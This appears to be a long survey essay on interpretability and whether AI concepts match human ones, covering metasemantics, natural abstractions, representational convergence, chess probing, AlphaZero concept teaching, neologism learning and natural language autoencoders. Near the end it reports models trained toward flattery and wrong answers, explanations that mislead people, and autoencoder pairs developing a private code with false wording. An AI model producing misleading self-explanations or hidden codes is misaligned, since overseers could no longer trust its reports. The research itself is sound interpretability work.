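We could also start from what people want interpretations for. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that Lucie applies for a mortgage and a bank's network gives her a score of 550, which is too low. She asks why the number is about her creditworthiness. The bank can show her ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but these don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever think this is the wrong place to look, because content depends largely on a system's relations to its surroundings and to society. Similarly, nobody could discover why a banknote is valuable by examining its threads, because its value depends on how people use it.

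They separate three levels of explanation, which they illustrate with the name "Aristotle".

| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | What does the name refer to? | Aristotle |
| Metasemantics | Why does it refer to him? | A causal chain of uses leads back to him |
| Meta-metasemantics | Why does the chain matter, and not the descriptions speakers have in mind? | People use names to pass on knowledge about distant things, and the chain makes that possible |

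Existing metasemantic theories rely too heavily on details of human life. For example, a person's visual experience may represent a snake partly because the person's ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes, but a network has no ancestors. Cappelen and Dever want to remove such details, but a theory reduced to "some relation to the environment" would explain nothing. To decide how much to keep, they ask what contents are for.

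Their answer adapts a proposal by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Suppose Alex wrongly thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and says, "She is honest, brave and generous." Bea is none of these things, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, is all three. An interpreter who wanted to give Alex as many true beliefs as possible would take "she" to mean Ceres. One who wanted to give him as much knowledge as possible would correctly choose Bea, because Alex can know by sight that Bea is in front of him but cannot know anyone's character from their face.

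Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the metasemantics that gives the most knowledge to the interpreter, rather than the system being interpreted, because people attribute contents to AI systems mainly to learn things. This is stricter than choosing whatever description is convenient, since it counts against labels that are convenient but misleading, such as the auditor's "debt". But people can't learn much from contents they don't understand, so the principle will tend to favour human concepts when several interpretations fit about equally well.

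Cappelen and Dever accept that an AI with its own interests might have reason to interpret us, or itself, by a different principle. They expect interests to matter at the higher levels of explanation but offer no general theory of which interests should count. Their proposal settles some choices for anyone who wants to learn from AI outputs. It would leave open whose aims determine the content if people and the system had different aims.

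### Contents that we lack

In a review of *Making AI Intelligible*, Mahant writes that an essential premise of the book is that AI outputs seem to mean the same as the corresponding human words. Cappelen and Dever later explored what would follow if they didn't, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. Suppose people in a town are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a system medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure, but no human category covers all three.

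This factor is at least a category that people might learn from examples, but the difference could go deeper. A system that redesigned its own maps might combine space, time and politics in ways that nobody could recognise as a map. Even a model that writes in English could be using our words to express contents other than their English ones. These possibilities resemble xeno-representations, and Cappelen and Dever do not present them as discoveries about actual models.

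They suggest relating such contents to human concepts when translation is impossible. In easy cases, a human concept may be similar enough to the alien one, or may capture part of it, as a verbal description captures part of a painting. In harder cases, the interpreter works out what role the alien content plays and substitutes a human content with a similar role.

Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with "ouch". According to some philosophers, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything true or false, so no statement can translate it. But "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses, and a listener who treats one as the other will usually respond sensibly. They call the result communication\*, with an asterisk because the two sides don't strictly share a content.

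Bridging is a practical way to use a model's output, but which human concept best substitutes for the model's category depends on the role chosen for it. Suppose a category is useful both for predicting which patients will die and for deciding whom to treat. The best substitute might be "danger of death" for a statistician and "likely to benefit from treatment" for a doctor. Bridging lets each of them use the output, but it doesn't show that either substitute is what the model represents.

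The alternative is to adopt the alien concept. A label like "F-4071" is not enough for this, and Cappelen and Dever would prefer a word with the same meaning as the system's own state. To introduce such a word, we would need to know what relation to the system would give it that meaning, which again depends on the system's metasemantics.

### How alien is too alien?

A system's metasemantics might be alien too. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the meaning of "snow is white" in the output of GPT-3, an early large language model, depends partly on how an archive collected the web pages that made up much of its training text. Either an AI's contents or the way they arise could be unfamiliar while the other is familiar.

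There has to be some limit on how things can be interpreted, or anything could mean anything. Alex might claim that a rock says it is snowing, because the positions of quartz crystals determine what rocks mean. This is unconvincing because nothing about those positions explains why the rock's statement would be true in some situations and false in others.

Cappelen and Dever compare the problem to identifying a recession among people who have no money or banks. A collapse in barter could be a recession for them because it slows their economy, but a widespread need for haircuts could not.

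When even the contents are unfamiliar, they look to the purpose of having contents. They imagine an AI that helps guide the world economy and that people assess by how well it does this. Its outputs seem to stand for probabilities over strategies in certain games. They argue that if interpreting the outputs this way makes the best sense of people's assessment, we have reason to count those probabilities as the AI's contents.

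On this account, an AI can be easier to understand than we would expect from its machinery, because people built it to do things they care about. Cappelen and Dever contrast such an AI with the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which shares no obvious goals with us. If we cannot find a role that contents play both in a system and in us, they suggest asking why contents have the role they do in us, and continuing to higher levels if necessary. They set no fixed stopping point, but allow that we might eventually conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to a system.

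This leaves the hardest cases unresolved. The economic AI is a manageable case because its designers gave it a task. But networks can also acquire states that serve no task anyone intended, and it is unclear whose purposes should guide the interpretation of those states.

*Constituting What Counts* proposes a more definite division of labour, in which people decide which lasting objects are in a scene and the machine infers the events and processes that involve them. In a hospital, for example, staff might specify the patients and wards, and a model might then infer how an infection is spreading. The justification is the need for accountability, not a claim that machines cannot identify objects. Human concepts have priority for objects as a matter of policy, but the model's categories of events could still differ from ours.

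### Keeping a log of thoughts

Chalmers takes a more permissive approach to AI systems in his work on propositional interpretability. The long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of what a system judges and aims at. The log would have to record whole propositions rather than just active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". It would also have to record the system's attitude to each proposition, since representing that an earthquake has happened is different from wanting one.

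Many people doubt that AI systems have minds, so Chalmers proposes generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. Researchers may also need attitudes that differ from ordinary belief and desire. If "belief" turned out to apply only to creatures with human psychology, Chalmers would introduce a broader notion that also covered machines.

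Contents can also be more general than what sentences express. What a mouse's inner map represents may not correspond to any sentence, but researchers could describe it as a spatial structure, or as the set of possible situations in which the map would be accurate. Such a description would not ensure that anyone understood the content. Nor would it determine which of several rival contents is correct, since we can specify the situations in which something is grue as precisely as those in which it is green.

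Chalmers keeps one link to rationality. A system should generally do what it believes will get it what it wants, since this is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. This requirement is much weaker than Williams's. It would apply to more systems, but it excludes fewer interpretations.

Chalmers also thinks that several explanations of the same behaviour can be correct at once. An account of a model's algorithm may predict its output better, while an account of its goals and judgements may show why it acted and what its actions have in common. Similarly, he holds that a mental state can have two contents, one that depends on the system's environment and one that depends only on what is inside the system. A log might therefore record the same thought as being about water or about "the clear liquid around here".

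This makes finding a single correct description less urgent, but some descriptions still conflict. One log might record that the model judged a bluish teacup to be green, and another that it judged the same cup to be vert. Someone who wants to know whether the model was honest has to decide which entry to compare with the model's words.

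## How far models' concepts depart from human ones

The two logs differ on the teacup only because the model's colour category and the English one have different boundaries. Researchers have begun to measure how common such differences are, and one hypothesis predicts that they are rare.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but someone who wants to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do needs only one number, the gear's angle. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the physical world is like this. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims:

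- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much simpler than the system contains all the information that is relevant far away from it.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Chaos is one reason to believe the first claim. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until old measurements are useless. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these help predict the box's distant future.

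If all three claims are true, physics, people and models supply nearly the same categories. But some of the claims could be true without the others. For example, all capable models might learn the same summaries while people use different ones.

The evidence that models' concepts are compatible with human ones is mostly indirect. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a post about how words get their meanings, starts from the fact that children can learn a word from a handful of examples. If a picture contains a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide them into those that fit a word and those that don't. A child who considered all these categories equally likely would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore favour a tiny fraction of the categories before they hear the word. This is a good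 argument that people share strong expectations about categories. But people also share a type of brain and a way of life, so a network might not have the same expectations.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when two minds can translate each other's concepts. A latent variable is something that a mind uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

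> Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
>
> Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once we know Λ, learning about one part gives us no further information about the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. For two regions of a gas at thermal equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Both regions have the same temperature, and once we know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one region give us no further information about those in the other.

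Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that every variable Bob could use determines Alice's if and only if hers is a natural latent. If Alice's variable is the temperature of the gas, for example, either region is enough to determine it, so any variable that accounts for everything the regions have in common must include it. Conversely, suppose that every variable Bob could use determines Alice's. He could use the complete state of the first region, which trivially satisfies mediation, so the first region alone must determine Alice's variable. By the same argument, the second region alone must also determine it, and this is what redundancy requires.

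The theorem guarantees that Alice's and Bob's variables determine each other, and so are recodings of each other, only if both are natural latents. If Bob instead uses the complete state of the first region, he can calculate Alice's temperature, but she can't recover his variable from hers, so his categories refine hers. The theorem also sets no limit on how complicated Bob's calculation might be. And natural latents don't always exist, since an exact one requires some quantity that has the same value in both parts and accounts for everything they have in common.

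Approximate matches between two sets of concepts are more common than exact ones. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* tests for an approximate match using measurements of about 150 irises. A standard program sorted the flowers into clusters twice, from different starting points. A flower's label in one run contained about 1.57 bits, and its label in the other run accounted for all but 0.22 bits of that, so the two runs found nearly the same categories. But both runs used the same program on the same simple data, so their agreement is much less surprising than agreement between a person and a language model would be.

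### A mind made of quantum fields

Wentworth has also described what would follow if the hypothesis failed. In his extreme example, an AI models the whole world in terms of quantum fields. It could simulate people in perfect detail and predict what they do, but its reasoning would never use categories such as "person" or "company". Our variables could still be calculated from the AI's, as in the theorem, but the calculation would be immensely long. To state an instruction about a company in the AI's own terms, someone would have to describe the company as a pattern of quantum fields.

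Such an AI could still hold a conversation. It might simulate how listeners would react to different sounds from its loudspeaker, then produce the sounds that it predicts will achieve its goal. It could perhaps also translate between its own concepts and human ones by predicting how a person would answer a question like "Does this still count as the company?" This is a reasonable hope if there is a person whose answer it can predict. If there isn't, the result depends on what the AI has learned to use in place of human judgement, which might be nothing like human judgement.

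In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth considers AIs whose categories are so alien that a faithful translation of a human concept would not fit inside the system. He thinks people could not then reliably give an AI human values or even instructions, and that interpretability would offer at best "weak correlative heuristics". He attributes the view that AI concepts will be fundamentally alien to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, and gives it a probability of about 10 to 20%.

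Yudkowsky replied that he expects an advanced AI's concepts to overlap with ours where they only serve to predict the natural world, as "electron" does. He expects them to differ more where they concern actions, and most where they depend on the AI's own workings. "Easy to understand" is a concept of this last kind, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI might instead sort problems by which of seven families of methods work on them. Most experiments so far have tested descriptive concepts, such as animals and colours, so they are a poor test of his prediction.

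### Do models agree with one another?

Convergence is the easiest of Wentworth's three claims to test on real networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and models increasingly represent the objects that cast them.

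Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because one may represent each input with 768 numbers and the other with 4,096, and the numbers have no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. For each input, they found the *k* inputs with the most similar activations in each network, called its *k* nearest neighbours, and calculated the fraction that the networks shared. Suppose *k* is 3 and a picture of a cat has a dog, a fox and a tiger as its nearest neighbours in one network, and a dog, a tiger and a sofa in the other. The score for that picture is two-thirds. The overall score is the average across all inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the captions.

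This measure ignores many differences in encoding. Rotating a network's activations, for example, changes the numbers but leaves every input with the same neighbours.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. But this agreement reached only 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. The score compares each picture's ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,024 pictures, in the two networks. On average the networks shared 1.6 of the ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

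"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because larger models are better at finding the best and simplest ones. It also proves that, in an idealised world, certain networks trained only on pictures would learn the same similarities as those trained only on text. Both would learn how often events occur together, which doesn't depend on how the events are observed. But the proof assumes that each observation captures everything about an event. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Consistent with this, image and text models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

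### What recalibration changed

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Many studies use measures that compare all the similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), instead of just the nearest neighbours. These measures give higher scores to wide networks, which use more numbers per input and so can match by coincidence more easily. For CKA, the score of two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is their width and *n* the number of inputs.

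Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 768 scores, which will tend to be high even if the networks have nothing in common.

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold, τ, that at most about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the real score, *s*:

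> calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

If *s* is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for instance, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely each measure of agreement tracked the language model's ability.

| Measure of agreement | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before calibration | After calibration |
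|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | The ten nearest inputs | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The correlation for overall similarity fell by about half, and Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic increase in calibrated CKA as models grew. The trend towards shared neighbours remained, but the distances between neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis and compatible with it, because networks with the same overall similarity structure would also have the same neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had also seen only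 "a very weak trend" with CKA. Their case therefore already rested mainly on neighbours.

Even agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million pictures and captions, and found an overlap of only about 1%. In a small collection, a cat's nearest neighbours may be various other animals, so two networks' neighbours can overlap just because both networks separate animals from buildings. When the collection has thousands of cats, the neighbours overlap only if both networks place the same cats close together. An overlap of 1% is still far above chance at that size, but it means that most of the nearest neighbours differ between the networks.

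*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a stronger form of convergence, reporting that some large-scale relations between inputs survive calibration and generally become more alike as models grow. So the dispute about overall structure remains open. Gröger and colleagues tested language models from 2022 and 2023, which is a serious limitation because the hypothesis is about what happens as models become more capable.

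### Agreement with people is a separate question

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates four claims: that models share some structure, that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it is the fundamental structure of reality. None of these claims is about human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that people can't describe.

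Similarity scores also don't show what the shared states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that these scores can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem, that of telling a state that stands for one thing from a state that stands for that thing or another. If a unit in another network fired at exactly the same bridges as the Golden Gate unit, we still wouldn't know whether the Golden Gate unit stands for that bridge alone or for a wider class.

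Where models do agree with people, the reason may be that they learned mostly from photographs people took and text people wrote, rather than the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues add that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This agreement is therefore only weak evidence about an AI that learned from some other source.

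### Human concepts in a chess network

In 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues made a direct comparison in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They looked for six human concepts in a network with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The concepts included control of the centre and knight outposts, where pawns support a knight deep in the opponent's position. The researchers used labelled positions from a collection of 1,500 compiled by experts, and trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18.

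The best probes detected most of the concepts with about 80 to 85% accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50 to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so players can't rely on memorised openings. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The best kind of probe, trained on ordinary chess, was less accurate on these positions, falling from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess.

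Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers become "alien". The evidence for the second conclusion is weak, because they looked only for human concepts. A probe's failure shows that a concept has become harder to read, but not what the network represents instead. The last layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that the network no longer needs. They may also store the concepts in an unexpected form, just as the Othello network seemed to represent colours badly until researchers probed for "mine" and "yours". A shortage of data may also have contributed, since the most flexible probe, which read the activations for the whole position, did worst even on ordinary chess, at 57 to 67%.

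### The odd one out

Researchers can also compare people and models without naming any concepts in advance. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind project in which people and vision models picked the odd one out of three pictures. Both chose the birthday cake when the other pictures showed a tapir and a sheep. But when the pictures showed a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish and most models chose the cat. The models seemed to rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

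The team then tried to make the models' groupings more human. They had millions of human judgements, but these covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large model directly. So they left one vision model unchanged and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human choices. The adapted model then made millions of similar choices about a million other pictures, and the team retrained other models on those choices.

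The retrained models agreed with people more often on every test. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the project's technical paper, reports tests at three levels of abstraction. In one of them, the human reliability score was 89.21%. This score measures how well people agree with one another, and the retrained models matched the majority's choice more often than that. The models improved most on coarse comparisons.

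The adapter succeeded using only information that the unchanged model already encoded. That model therefore already distinguished the animals in the ways that matter to people, but it gave more weight to other similarities.

Retraining also made models better at learning a new category from one picture and at handling unfamiliar types of image. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, because categories that reflect the world's structure should help with many tasks. But people also chose the tests' categories, which favors models that group things as people do.

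### Four kinds of difference

Much of the evidence fits recoding, in which a model makes the same distinctions as people but in different terms. "Mine" and "yours" in Othello are one example, and colour may be another. Huh and colleagues found that the distances between colours that language models learn from text closely match how similar the colours look to people. They got roughly the same arrangement when they calculated distances from how often colours occur together in pictures.

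Models also often have finer categories than most people know. But a model with fine categories may not make much use of the coarser human ones. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but doesn't capture what a car and an aeroplane have in common.

The fox and the starfish are the clearest evidence that models' concepts cut across ours, since grouping pictures by background and texture does not follow our division of animals. But the experiment measured overall similarity and did not identify a specific category in the models whose boundary crosses one of ours.

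None of these comparisons shows that a model has a category for which people have no similar concept. The chess network's later layers might contain such categories, but nobody has shown that they do. Touch and smell might be better places to look, because people have relatively few words for them. Pierucci and colleagues discuss networks that learn from electronic noses and touch sensors, which divide up the world differently from our senses. They also describe a network whose arrangement of molecules by odour predicts distantly related animals' behavioural and neural responses to smells. A category in such a network could therefore be natural in Wentworth's sense even if no human language had a word for it.

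### Where researchers have looked

Researchers have not confirmed any model concept that lacks a human counterpart, but this is less informative because they have not searched widely for one. Pierucci and colleagues compare this absence to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no alien civilisations in a universe that seems to have room for many. Similarly, networks could represent an enormous variety of categories, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones.

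They think the methods largely explain this. Other tools besides probes also depend on human categories. Researchers have to choose a contrast, such as flattering versus frank answers, before they can look for a direction that separates the two. Even the features of sparse autoencoders are usually judged by whether people can label them. In one of the exceptions, researchers searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts new to human experts.

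Suppose a network uses 1,000 categories, and researchers probe it for 100 human concepts and find 90. They could get this result whether people would recognise all of the other 910 categories or none of them. The result is good evidence that the network has many human concepts, but almost no evidence about its other categories.

A less biased search would rank the patterns in a network by how much they affect its output, whether or not anyone can name them. Researchers could then draw a random sample, ask people to describe each pattern from examples, and test each description by using it to predict when the pattern occurs in new inputs. The share of patterns that nobody could describe well enough would be a rough upper estimate of the share without a human counterpart, because people would also fail to describe some patterns that have one. However, the result would depend on how researchers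 divided the network into patterns, and separately trained sparse autoencoders often divide the same network differently.

Researchers can also measure how much a translation into English loses. Pierucci and colleagues discuss natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description and then try to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Poor reconstruction shows that some information was lost, but not that the information lies outside human concepts, because a clumsy description can also leave out something ordinary.

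Wentworth's plan starts from the environment instead. Researchers would simulate a physical system in detail and calculate which summaries carry information to distant parts of it. They could then check whether people recognise those summaries and, separately, whether networks trained on the simulation learn them. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* calls the ideal tool for this an "abstraction thermometer", though the necessary algorithms did not exist when Wentworth proposed it. Researchers would not need human labels to choose which concepts to look for. But they could test concepts about gases or gears much more easily than flattery or sarcasm, because nobody can simulate a conversation from its physical details.

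## Whether people can learn or name a model's concepts

If a wider search found a category that people lack, people might still be able to learn it, which would make the human standard less restrictive. But a model's categories may be harder to teach than "grue", because nobody knows in advance what they are or how to put them into words.

### Lessons from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

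They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they wrote as a list of numbers, *v*. To find these directions without human labels, they used the way AlphaZero chooses moves. The program explores many possible continuations of a game and prefers one of them. If a concept explains that preference, activations should score at least as high on *v* along the preferred line of play as along a worse one:

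> *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. When a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries 0. They looked only at positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts the program learned late in training.

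They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of the relevant moves. They trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To check for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its list of numbers more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

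The novelty filter compares how people and AlphaZero play, which may differ from what they understand. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because a simpler plan is more likely to beat a tired opponent. A candidate's rejection also doesn't necessarily mean that people couldn't understand it, since some rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to only one position.

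### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts or told the players which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

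| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles, or 25%, to 24 of 51, or 47%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further out, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to prepare to sacrifice a pawn next to its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

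Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what these two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. Their best description is that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but this description would also fit a great deal of good chess.

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.12. But if each concept is treated as one data point, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than reported.

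A bigger problem is that no grandmasters studied other puzzles for comparison. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players at this level already look for such moves. They did make the comparison for the student network, which learned more from a concept's puzzles than from random AlphaZero positions. But training on the concept puzzles also improved it more when it was tested on random positions, so those puzzles may have taught chess better in general.

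The study is therefore fair evidence that top players can learn something useful from AlphaZero, but weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers had extracted. It is even weaker evidence that people can learn concepts without a human counterpart, because every grandmaster already knows about sacrificing pieces and provoking weaknesses. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies such ideas and how it combines them.

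### Adding a word to a model's vocabulary

The grandmasters learned without new words, but in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) coined words that a language model could use and then asked the model what those words meant.

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and left everything else in the model unchanged. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and paired these with answers that showed some quality, such as flattery. They then adjusted the word's embedding until the model tended to produce similar answers. They used 2,100 training examples for each word.

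Next they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word and for longer descriptions of it. Since a model can easily make up an explanation, they tested each synonym and description by putting it into the request in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from Gemma's usual ones, and 100% means they showed the quality as strongly as the training examples did.

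| Quality of the answers | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence only | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average for all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked surprisingly well, considering that Gemma was given only examples of the qualities and no definitions. However, a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, combined Gemma's answers to a dozen questions into each description, so their success was not due to Gemma alone.

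Some of the synonyms made little sense to people but still worked. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. The researchers took this for a mistake until they asked for "a lack answer". Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Similarly, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering. Conversely, "detailed" is a sensible synonym for a word that means "long", but asking for a detailed answer did not make Gemma's answers longer.

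Machine-only synonyms are a reason not to take a model's explanations at face value. An explanation can pass plug-in evaluation and still mislead a person, because the evaluation tests only the explanation's effect on the model. But "lack" doesn't show that Gemma has a concept that people don't. People understand brevity, and could perhaps guess that a "lack answer" has something missing. The unusual part is the connection between the word and the concept. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project, adds that "lack" captured the terse tone of the training examples better than "single-sentence" did.

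People also chose nearly all the qualities in these experiments. The main exception was "likely", which described answers to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. A new word for this quality worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the request. "Likely" is closer to a model-native concept, because a model's own probabilities determine what falls under it. But the experiment tested only whether Gemma could learn the concept, so for people the new word would so far be just a label, like "F-4071".

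### Describing activations in English

A word trained on examples can express only what the examples have in common. To find out what a model is representing at a particular moment, researchers need to translate its activations. Natural language autoencoders do this with two networks adapted from the model under study. A verbalizer describes the activation in English, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

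Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Both networks first learned from summaries of text that Claude had written, because without this start the verbalizer produced nonsense. They then trained together to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible. The researchers measured success as follows:

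> score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial summaries. By this measure, the English descriptions leave out 20 to 40% of the variation in the activations.

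The descriptions capture some content the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse and its house, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the edit, such as one ending in "mouse".

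But many details in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones. The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, and does not directly reward them for being true or even readable.

This allows the verbalizer and reconstructor to develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "the text mentions a king" whenever a text is about treaties, and the reconstructor might learn to interpret that sentence as meaning treaties. The score would be high, but the sentence would mislead a human reader. In an artificial setting where researchers knew the correct descriptions, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs consistently developed codes in which reconstruction depended on false wording.

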